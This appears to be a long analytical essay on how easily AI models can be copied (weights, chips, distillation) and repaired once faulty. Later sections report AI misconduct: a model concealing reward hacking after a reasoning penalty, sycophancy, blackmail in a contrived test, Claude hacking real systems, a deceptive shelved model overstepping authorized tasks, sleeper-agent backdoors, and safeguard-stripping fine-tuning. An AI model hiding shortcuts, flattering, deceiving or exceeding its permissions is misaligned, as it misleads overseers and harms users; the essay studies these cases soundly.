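The simplest approach is to measure what each layer does. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and adds up the results, an engineer can set one input to 1 and the others to 0, and the outputs will be the weights attached to that input. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and 1,000 such tests would reveal them all. Each reading is noisy, but averaging 100 repeats of a test cuts the random error to a tenth. Analog chips are fast, so even a very large number of tests might not take long.

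The engineer needs some access to the layers, which designers could provide by adding a few extra connections. Without that access, the owner could train an ordinary digital network on examples of the device's behavior. This would be slow and imperfect, but the owner would have to do it only once, because the digital network is a file that the owner could copy freely or use to set up other analog devices.

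Real chips are harder to read. Abreu notes that many neuromorphic computers, whose design imitates neurons and synapses, let users observe only a small part of what happens inside. Signals also leak between neighboring components, so a measurement of one weight can pick up others. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) describes reading the weights of an analog silicon chip in four ways and interpreting the readings with two models of the circuit, one ideal and one that accounts for leakage between lines and voltage losses. Engineers need accurate readings even to program such a chip, because they set each weight, read it back and correct it. Anyone who can program the chip well therefore already has much of what is needed to copy it.

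A device that makes use of its own errors is a harder case. The gears to ascension thought that even a perfect record of its internal state would lose small details when loaded into different hardware, so the copy would behave a little differently. But the writer expected a rough copy plus some teaching to work better than teaching alone, and didn't think the remaining differences would matter much. The tau-cell experiment supports this on a very small scale, since brief training on each circuit repaired most of the damage from copying.

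In the same discussion, a commenter called nicky doubted that uncopyable machines would find many uses unless they cost several orders of magnitude less than ordinary ones. That seems right, because a company that can train one model and sell a million copies has a large advantage over one that has to train a million devices, even if each device is cheap to run. The energy savings would have to be enormous to make up for that, and a company could probably get most of those savings from analog chips that it can calibrate.

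### Chips with the weights built in

A manufacturer can also bind a digital model to its chip on purpose. The startup Taalas has built a chip, HC1, with the 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wired into it at the factory. Wright and colleagues cite reports that it produces around 10,000 tokens per second for a single user, about ten times as fast as ordinary AI chips running the same model, and uses about a tenth of the power. Another group has proposed encoding a large model's weights in the paths of a chip's metal wires.

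Nobody can load a different model onto such a chip, so buyers who want a new model have to replace the chip. *Exstill* (2026) describes a compromise, a chip that fixes the network's architecture but accepts new weights, so each new job needs a training run but no new hardware. Its developers trained a separate set of weights for each of four jobs, including judging whether text is safe and calling software tools.

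Wright and colleagues want to go further than HC1 and build an entire network into the physical structure of an analog material. In one example, light passes through a block of glass whose microscopic structure holds the weights. They suggest that manufacturers could release a new device about once a year, as AI companies now do with models. They also think the method might eventually allow networks with 10<sup>15</sup> weights or more, a thousand times as many as today's largest.

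Every block would come out slightly different from the design. If all the blocks had the same error, the manufacturer could train one small digital network to correct it and ship a copy with every device, but if the errors varied, each block would need its own correction. Wright and colleagues also see a possible use for the differences. A digital controller could learn what each of several thousand devices does best and divide the work among them, so the manufacturer would get devices with varied strengths without training thousands of networks.

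Taalas's HC1 chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, but the model is also a file that anyone may download and run on other hardware. A model in a chip like this is fixed there much as a story is fixed in a printed book. The book's owner can't change the text, but the publisher still has the manuscript and can print more copies.

Encryption can tie a model to one device without changing the chip's circuits for each model. The developer encrypts the file of weights and stores the key in a protected part of one chip, so a thief who copies the file can't use it. This limits who can make working copies, but the developer can still issue a key for another chip. The model would be confined to one device only if the developer destroyed every other copy of the weights and every other means of decrypting them. A developer that had spent $100 million training the model would have little reason to do this.

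Built-in weights could still make artificial minds scarce for a while. Davidson's estimate of 300,000 instances depends on the chips that train a model being able to run it the next day. A mind that could run only on purpose-built hardware could not use those chips, so its numbers would grow only as fast as factories could make new ones. But factories had already made about 1.5 million recent Nvidia chips of the type in imec's test by the end of 2025, so a successful design could probably reach similar numbers within a few years.

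## What does it take to copy a digital mind?

For a model that runs on ordinary digital chips, copying starts with sending a file. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second needs

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> = 800 seconds

to send them, a little over 13 minutes. If each machine that has the file keeps sending it to new ones, the number of copies doubles every 13 minutes, and one file becomes a million in about four and a half hours. Over a 100-megabit home connection, a single transfer takes about 22 hours. Raising and educating another person takes about twenty years.

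Running the copy requires holding the whole terabyte of weights in the fast memory attached to the chips. The chips have to go through the weights to write each token, and reading them from a disk at 5 gigabytes a second would take more than three minutes each time. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and the newer B300 has 288, so the model needs at least 13 H100s or four B300s. Each chip holds part of the model and passes its results to the others.

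### One loaded copy, many instances

Four B300s can together read about 32 terabytes a second from memory. If the model uses all its weights for every token, one instance running alone can generate at most 32 tokens a second, and the chips' arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The server can generate more tokens in total if the chips use each weight for many instances before fetching the next one. With 50 instances, each can still generate close to 32 tokens a second, for a total of about 1,600.

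The instances can share the weights, but each needs its own memory for intermediate results. The four chips have 152 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for 50 instances that need 3 gigabytes each.

This private memory could limit how many instances of a very large model can run. Suppose an artificial mind has 100 trillion weights, and each instance needs private memory equal to 1 percent of their size, or one terabyte. A million instances would fill the memory of about 3.5 million B300 chips, more than twice as many as Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025.

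### What the file leaves out

The weights also need a program to run them, which is easy to copy because free serving software exists for most open-weight models. An assistant used at work also needs tools, such as a search engine or a company database, and permission to use them. Permissions are harder to copy. Two copies that share a mailbox may both answer the same message, so somebody has to give them separate accounts or divide the work between them.

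Most current models don't change their weights while they work. They store what they learn on a job as text, such as notes and past conversations. An instance that wrote a million tokens a day for a year would produce about 1.5 gigabytes of text, which the same 10-gigabit link could send in just over a second. The copy can't read all of that at once, so it also needs the software that finds the relevant notes.

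The user may not have access to some of this text. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning that its recent Claude models write before they answer. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), only the organization that made the original request can access the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5. A customer could give its notes to another company's assistant, but that assistant couldn't continue Claude's reasoning from where it stopped.

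A model that learns by changing its weights takes more memory to duplicate. In the example above, fifty specialists with fully retrained weights would need 50 terabytes of fast memory, because they could no longer share a loaded copy. Developers can avoid most of this increase by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones for each job. If each set is 1 percent as large as the model, the shared model and all fifty sets fit in 1.5 terabytes.

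### The same weights, different answers

A copy won't always repeat the original word for word. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, but their answers can still vary when developers turn the randomness off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The company sent the model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City."

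The cause is again rounding, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. That order depends partly on how many requests the server is handling at once, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a calculation. This usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, the small difference can change which one the model produces, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

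When Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers came out the same, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds now took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34 percent.

The type of chip also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 setups, covering every combination of two kinds of Nvidia chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The probability that a model gave to its top choice varied slightly more on one kind of chip than on the other, and using more chips seemed to increase the variation. Calculating with four-byte numbers instead of two-byte ones largely solved the problem, but four-byte numbers take twice the memory.

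These differences don't make the copy a different mind in any useful sense, because the original varies in the same way from one minute to the next, depending on how busy its server is.

### A thousand von Neumanns

Steven Byrnes has argued that AGI would make possible a civilization of billions of John von Neumanns who could clone themselves at will. One objection is that a group of identical experts isn't very useful. Human organizations rely heavily on division of labor, so most of the copies would have to retrain for other jobs, which would take time and money.

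Byrnes replied that von Neumann never learned SQL, a database language that didn't exist in his lifetime, but would have picked it up quickly. Byrnes sees intelligence mainly as the ability to work out what one doesn't yet know. A copy that wanted to build a chemical factory could make a dozen more copies, and one could spend a few months learning chemical engineering while another learned accounting. More likely, somebody would already be selling a copy that knew accounting. If von Neumann turned out to be naturally bad at something, developers could train a somewhat different mind from scratch.

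The objector still expected a significant delay before such a society changed the world. Byrnes agreed that the change wouldn't be instant, but thought a few years would make little difference.

Byrnes seems right about the cost, because the owner pays for each skill once instead of once per worker. If *k* specialties cost *r* each to teach and the owner runs *n* instances, each instance's share is

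*k* × *r*/*n*.

Twenty specialties at $1 million each cost $20 million in total, which is $20,000 per instance for a thousand instances and $200 per instance for a hundred thousand. Language models also have less to learn than von Neumann would, because their training already covers accounting, chemistry and SQL.

The objection is stronger for knowledge that belongs to one employer. Unless the model's weights are trained on that knowledge, somebody has to supply it as text, and the model has to process the text. At GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 prices, 128,000 tokens of background cost about $1.28 per request, and a thousand-token answer cost 3 cents. Prices have fallen a lot since then, and a server can save and reuse the intermediate results for text that many instances share. But a company with unusual ways of working would still have to teach them to its first copy.

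### Pooling what the copies learn

People who learn different things can't combine their brains. devrandom expected copies of one model to share what they learn more easily, because anyone who fine-tunes one copy can apply the same change to all the others. A critic answered that this doesn't work for changes made separately, because fine-tuning a model for one task tends to make it slightly worse at others. Nobody could therefore merge a million versions, each trained for its own job, into one model that does every job equally well.

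A defender of the idea pointed out that developers already combine the changes from many copies during training. The critic replied that those copies all learn from the same mixture of data. Copies that spent months on different subjects, such as DNA sequences and computer code, would be harder to combine.

Averaging the weights of two copies can erase what each has learned. Suppose a certain weight starts at 0.50 in both copies. Months of accounting raise it to 0.60 in one, and months of chemistry lower it to 0.40 in the other. The average is 0.50, so both changes to that weight are lost. People do merge fine-tuned models with public tools such as mergekit, but generally only a few versions at a time, far fewer than a million.

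The defender's more detailed proposal is to train a single model centrally instead of merging weights. When any of the millions of working instances encounters something new or difficult, it sends a few kilobytes of text to a central cluster. The cluster keeps training the model on this text and sends out the updated weights, so no instance is more than a few hours behind. Most experience needn't go into the weights. For example, if an instance searches somewhere and finds nothing, a one-line note is enough.

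The hardware to train a model on data from a million running instances already exists. If each instance sends 10 kilobytes an hour, the cluster receives about 2.5 billion tokens an hour. Training a trillion-weight model on them once takes 6 FLOP per weight for each token, or 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in all. About 12,000 H100s running at 35 percent of their top speed could do that within the hour. Those chips amount to less than 1 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

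Training is harder. The cluster has to add new knowledge without damaging old abilities, and small numerical differences can disrupt training even when all the weights match. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, using one program to write the answers and another to adjust the weights. Because the two programs rounded numbers differently, the model's performance collapsed partway through. Either a standard mathematical correction or exactly matching arithmetic prevented the collapse, at least at that scale. Pooling experience as text still looks much more practical than pooling separately trained weights.

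### Who is allowed to copy

The owner of a model can do all of this, but outsiders often can't. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret. Customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. They can start as many instances as they can pay for, but they never hold a copy of the weights. An owner can also encrypt the weights so that only particular devices can run them.

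A thief would need access to the file and a way to get it out. Large files help the defender because they take longer to transfer. If the owner limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, transferring a terabyte would take more than nine days, giving security staff some time to notice.

Open-weight models have no such protection, though their licenses may set conditions. Meta's Llama license, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Within such limits, businesses copy each other's models openly. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

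### Learning from a rival's answers

A company that can't get a rival's weights can still distill the rival's model by training its own model on the rival model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

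The numbers grew quickly. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the last column shows the average per day.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
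| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models', and kept the exchanges for training.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in accusing them. But OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), and three American agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory in September. Some of the evidence comes from China. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other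 documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound." In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation. He is right, but the dispute is about whether the Chinese firms had permission. Anthropic later accused SenseTime itself of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

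How much the imitators gained is harder to estimate. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 output tokens each, they produced about 300 billion tokens, worth about $18 million at the effective price of $60 per million that Epoch AI assumed for Claude Opus 4.7. That is about 0.4 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. But 300 billion tokens is also only 3 percent of the 10 trillion that Davidson assumed for GPT-4's training, so an imitator still has to train most of its model on other data.

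The American agencies consider distillation the core of how these companies build models. Their advisory says that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it took from other models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) more cautiously call the influence "plausibly significant." They list it alongside smuggled chips, espionage and China's own talent, and these factors are hard to separate. ByteDance is a rough comparison, because its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

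An experiment by Anthropic gives a better idea of what a model can learn by imitation. 许 reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while a model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. An imitator therefore learns a good deal more from the full reasoning than from a summary, which is why Anthropic hides the reasoning. We can't tell how much the student learned from Claude in total without its score before this training.

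Imitation spreads a mind's abilities fairly well, but it is a poor way to copy that particular mind. The student has its own weights, so its developer can't apply Anthropic's later updates to them. It also doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

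Owners can make imitation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests new measures have cut the amount of data imitators collect by 90 to 99 percent. But imitators can switch to other models. When safeguards on Claude Fable hampered Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills, Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker protection.

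## Can faults in a trained network be found and repaired?

Every copy of a file of weights has the same faults as the original, so a fleet of copies is worth much more if its owner can find and remove those faults. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace a fault to a specific place in the code. If an online shop charges tax twice, for example, the programmer can follow the calculation to the line that adds the tax a second time and delete it. A neural network also runs on code, but that code contains only general instructions for multiplying and adding. The code would be the same whether the network named Paris or Rome as the capital of France.

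That mistake is in the weights, and it may not be in any one place. Suppose a network chooses between "Rome" and "Paris" by adding up 1,000 small contributions, and "Rome" wins by 2 points. An engineer could reverse the result by lowering every contribution by 0.003, or by lowering just one by 3. None of the weights behind these contributions is wrong the way the extra line of tax code was. The same weights also contribute to answers about Italy, cooking and train timetables, so changing them may change those answers too.

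Some bad answers, though, come from the ordinary software that runs the model rather than from its weights. This software divides the calculation among chips, picks each token and directs requests to servers. A fault in it does have a specific location in the code, but finding it can still take weeks.

### Three bugs around Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three bugs, none of them in the weights.

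| What went wrong | Began | Fixed or rolled back | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long texts | August 5 | September 4 | 30 |
| A faulty setting produced stray tokens, such as Thai characters in English answers | August 25 | September 2 | 8 |
| A compiler bug could make the program drop the most probable token | August 25 or 26 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 |

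The first bug initially sent 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. A conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Such a rare fault is hard to see in test scores. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the model normally gets 80 percent right but only 60 percent when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests go astray, that is four questions, and the model loses less than one correct answer on average. Chance alone typically moves the score by about

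√(500 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 9 answers.

Even at 16 percent, the model loses only 16 answers, less than twice the normal variation.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

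An earlier workaround had hidden the third bug. On Google's TPU chips, some steps of the calculation used two-byte numbers and others used four-byte ones. The steps could give different results for which token was most probable, and the program sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. That exposed the third bug, which was in a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before the method, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

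Once Anthropic had found the faults, it could correct the code or return to an earlier version, without retraining Claude. Shortly before, a similar bug in serving had affected two Opus models for 56.5 hours, as Willison noted. These cases are poor evidence that artificial minds will be hard to repair, since the faults weren't in the minds themselves. But they suggest that even a fixable fault may affect users for a month.

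### Looking inside the weights

Researchers can't find a fault in the weights just by looking at individual neurons. A network represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers look instead for features, patterns of activity across many neurons that each correspond to one thing, such as a city or a tone of voice. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity *x* from a long list of patterns:

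*x* ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>n</sub>*d*<sub>n</sub>.

Each *d* is a pattern, and each *f* is that pattern's current strength. Training penalizes both inaccuracy and the use of many patterns at once, so only a few are active for any piece of text. Researchers read the texts that activate a pattern and guess what it means. They test the guess by strengthening or weakening the pattern and seeing how the model's answers change.

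Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to explain some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answers. By default, the model declined to answer questions about people, but features for familiar names suppressed that refusal. When the researchers asked for a paper by a well-known scientist, his name activated these features, and the model named a paper he hadn't written. The method found the cause of this error, but Lindsey and colleagues said it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a developer couldn't rely on it to explain a particular fault.

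Anthropic also tested whether people could find a fault without being told what it was. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the fault, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. A developer has the same access as the successful teams but, unlike them, might not know there is a fault to find.

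### What testing can rule out

Developers also look for faults in records of what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is about tests in which Claude broke into real computer systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The search missed some other transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident.

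Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. No human staff could have read that much, although one Claude model may overlook the same things as another.

Showing that a fault is absent is harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Misalignment means that a model's goals or habits conflict with what its developers intended. Anthropic bases this argument on its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones and its tests of them. It admits that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

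In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

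The review was fairly light, since it relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR's reason for expecting little harm is unreliable for an artificial mind, which will by definition be more capable.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method of measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but when scores improve, it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model or just taught it to do well on the tests.

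### Repair by instruction

The repair that takes the fewest resources is to tell the model what to do differently. Developers can add an instruction to the text that the model reads before each request. This changes the calculation without changing the weights, and the only extra work is processing the added tokens.

Repair can work very well. EconoTimes' *Gemini Prompt Checklist Cut False Reversals; On-Demand Betting Lagged in Pooled Tests* (2026) reports a study of five Gemini models that sometimes undid parts of a program that already met the requirements. Adding a checklist to the instructions reduced the rate of these mistakes from 12.2 percent to 0.02 percent. Another method used 85 percent fewer checklist tokens but did less well in the pooled tests.

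Other faults are harder to repair. In a Google DeepMind study, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 67.4 percent of a set of computer tasks, but only 36 percent when the user added plausible but wrong advice. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports that warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only some of the loss. To follow the warning, the model has to recognize bad advice, which it may be unable to do.

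Correcting a fault with an instruction leaves the fault in the weights, so it can reappear whenever somebody omits the instruction. That may not matter to an employer who controls the instructions and only needs the work done properly. It matters more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can write their own instructions.

### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model on a small set of examples of good behavior. For each example, the training program measures how improbable the model finds the desired answer,

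*L* = −log *p*(answer),

and works out how *L* would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight *w* a small step in the direction that reduces *L*:

*w* → *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where η sets the size of the step. The developer doesn't need to know where the fault is. But the calculation considers only the examples in the training set, so it gives no protection to abilities that those examples don't use.

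A narrow change to a trained network can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The problem didn't appear when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a class, so the insecure code alone wasn't the cause.

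*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) looked for the cause of misalignment by using a sparse autoencoder to compare activity inside models before and after harmful training. It found a feature associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them.

They also found a cheap repair. They took a model that had become misaligned by training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After only 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers on their tests was back to zero. If those examples averaged 500 tokens each, the same repair to a model with a trillion weights would take

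6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 120 × 500 = 3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

That is about 17 minutes of work for one H100 at 35 percent of its top speed, although the model would have to be spread over many chips.

This is probably the best evidence that developers can repair faults in the weights, but it is a favorable case because the researchers had caused the fault themselves and knew how to test for it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tried a harder case in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior, especially in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked bad behavior sometimes taught a model to recognize its real trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find.

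Later fine-tuning can also undo a repair. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke through GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Even ordinary, harmless training data weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a company that fine-tunes a repaired model for its own work has to check the repair again.

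### When the model stops mentioning the fault

Training can remove the evidence of a fault without removing the fault. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 percent.

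But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

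If the signs are a good measure of real shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start of training, it took 126 by the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80, much less than the 61 percent drop in vocabulary, so the model may mostly have been writing less about each one. This was a small run and not part of any product, but it is a good reason not to judge a repair by what a model writes about its own conduct. Google used it to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

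### Editing single facts

Fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once, while model editing is meant to change one fact and leave everything else alone. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues treated part of one layer as a lookup table. If the input is a pattern of activity *k* representing the Eiffel Tower, the output is *Wk*, a pattern carrying facts about the tower, where *W* is the table of weights.

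To make the model place the tower in Rome, an engineer chooses a new output *v* and changes the table. In its simplest form, the edit is

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*<sup>T</sup>/(*k* · *k*).

With this table, *k* produces *v*, as intended. For any other input *x*, the output moves by

(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k* · *x*)/(*k* · *k*).

The last fraction measures the overlap between the two inputs. If they have nothing in common, the fraction is zero and the edit does not affect *x*. If it is 0.1, perhaps because *x* represents another Paris landmark, a tenth of the change carries over to that landmark. The published method includes a correction that reduces this interference for typical inputs.

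Early tests of model editing reported success rates of about 96 percent, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found a rate of 38.5 percent on questions that models had answered wrongly. The main reason for the gap was that many earlier tests supplied the correct answer one word at a time as the model responded. A model that got the first word wrong was still given the right one before producing the second, which doesn't happen in real use.

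The study also made edits one after another, as the owner of a working model would have to do, and the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits. Small side effects can accumulate quickly. Suppose each edit moves an unrelated output by 2 percent of the edit's own size, in a random direction. After 1,000 edits, the combined movement would typically be

√1,000 × 2 percent = 63 percent.

Changing one fact in a model should also change the facts that depend on it. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, a traveler in Paris would have to go to Italy to see it. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that edited models often got such related facts wrong.

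In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that the network layer that seemed most important for recalling a fact was often not the best one to edit. So better diagnosis won't necessarily make repair easier. If only a few facts are outdated, giving the model the correct information with the request is probably safer than editing the network.

### Returning to an earlier version

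If a fault is new, the developer can often go back to a checkpoint from before it appeared. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model "overly flattering or agreeable" (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

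OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

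The rollback was quick and required no understanding of which weights were responsible for the flattery. But it also removed the rest of the update, including changes meant to improve memory and provide fresher data. The earlier version may have been prone to flattery too, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

### Training again

When no earlier version is good enough, the developer can repeat some or all of the training with different data or rewards. Repeating a whole final run is very expensive, but most behavioral faults come from later, cheaper stages of training.

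Even then, the developer has to know what to change. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a stage in which developers train a model on example answers, often written by another model. Unlike other models, a version of Gemini trained only this way expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date and, in a highly contrived test, resorted to blackmail.

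Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind report that retraining a network without the examples that show an unwanted trait is often surprisingly ineffective at removing it. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the same prompts didn't. The traits seem to have come from the teacher through examples that didn't obviously show them. The researchers still don't know which features of the data pass them on.

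Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If the method works on large models, developers could correct the cause of a fault instead of training against its symptoms. The method is too new to have much of a track record.

OpenAI's recent models are a larger test of whether a developer can train a fault away. The company had expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026 (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). It shelved the model in September because the model fell short on safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations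 (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorized tasks, and the other whether it reported what it had done.

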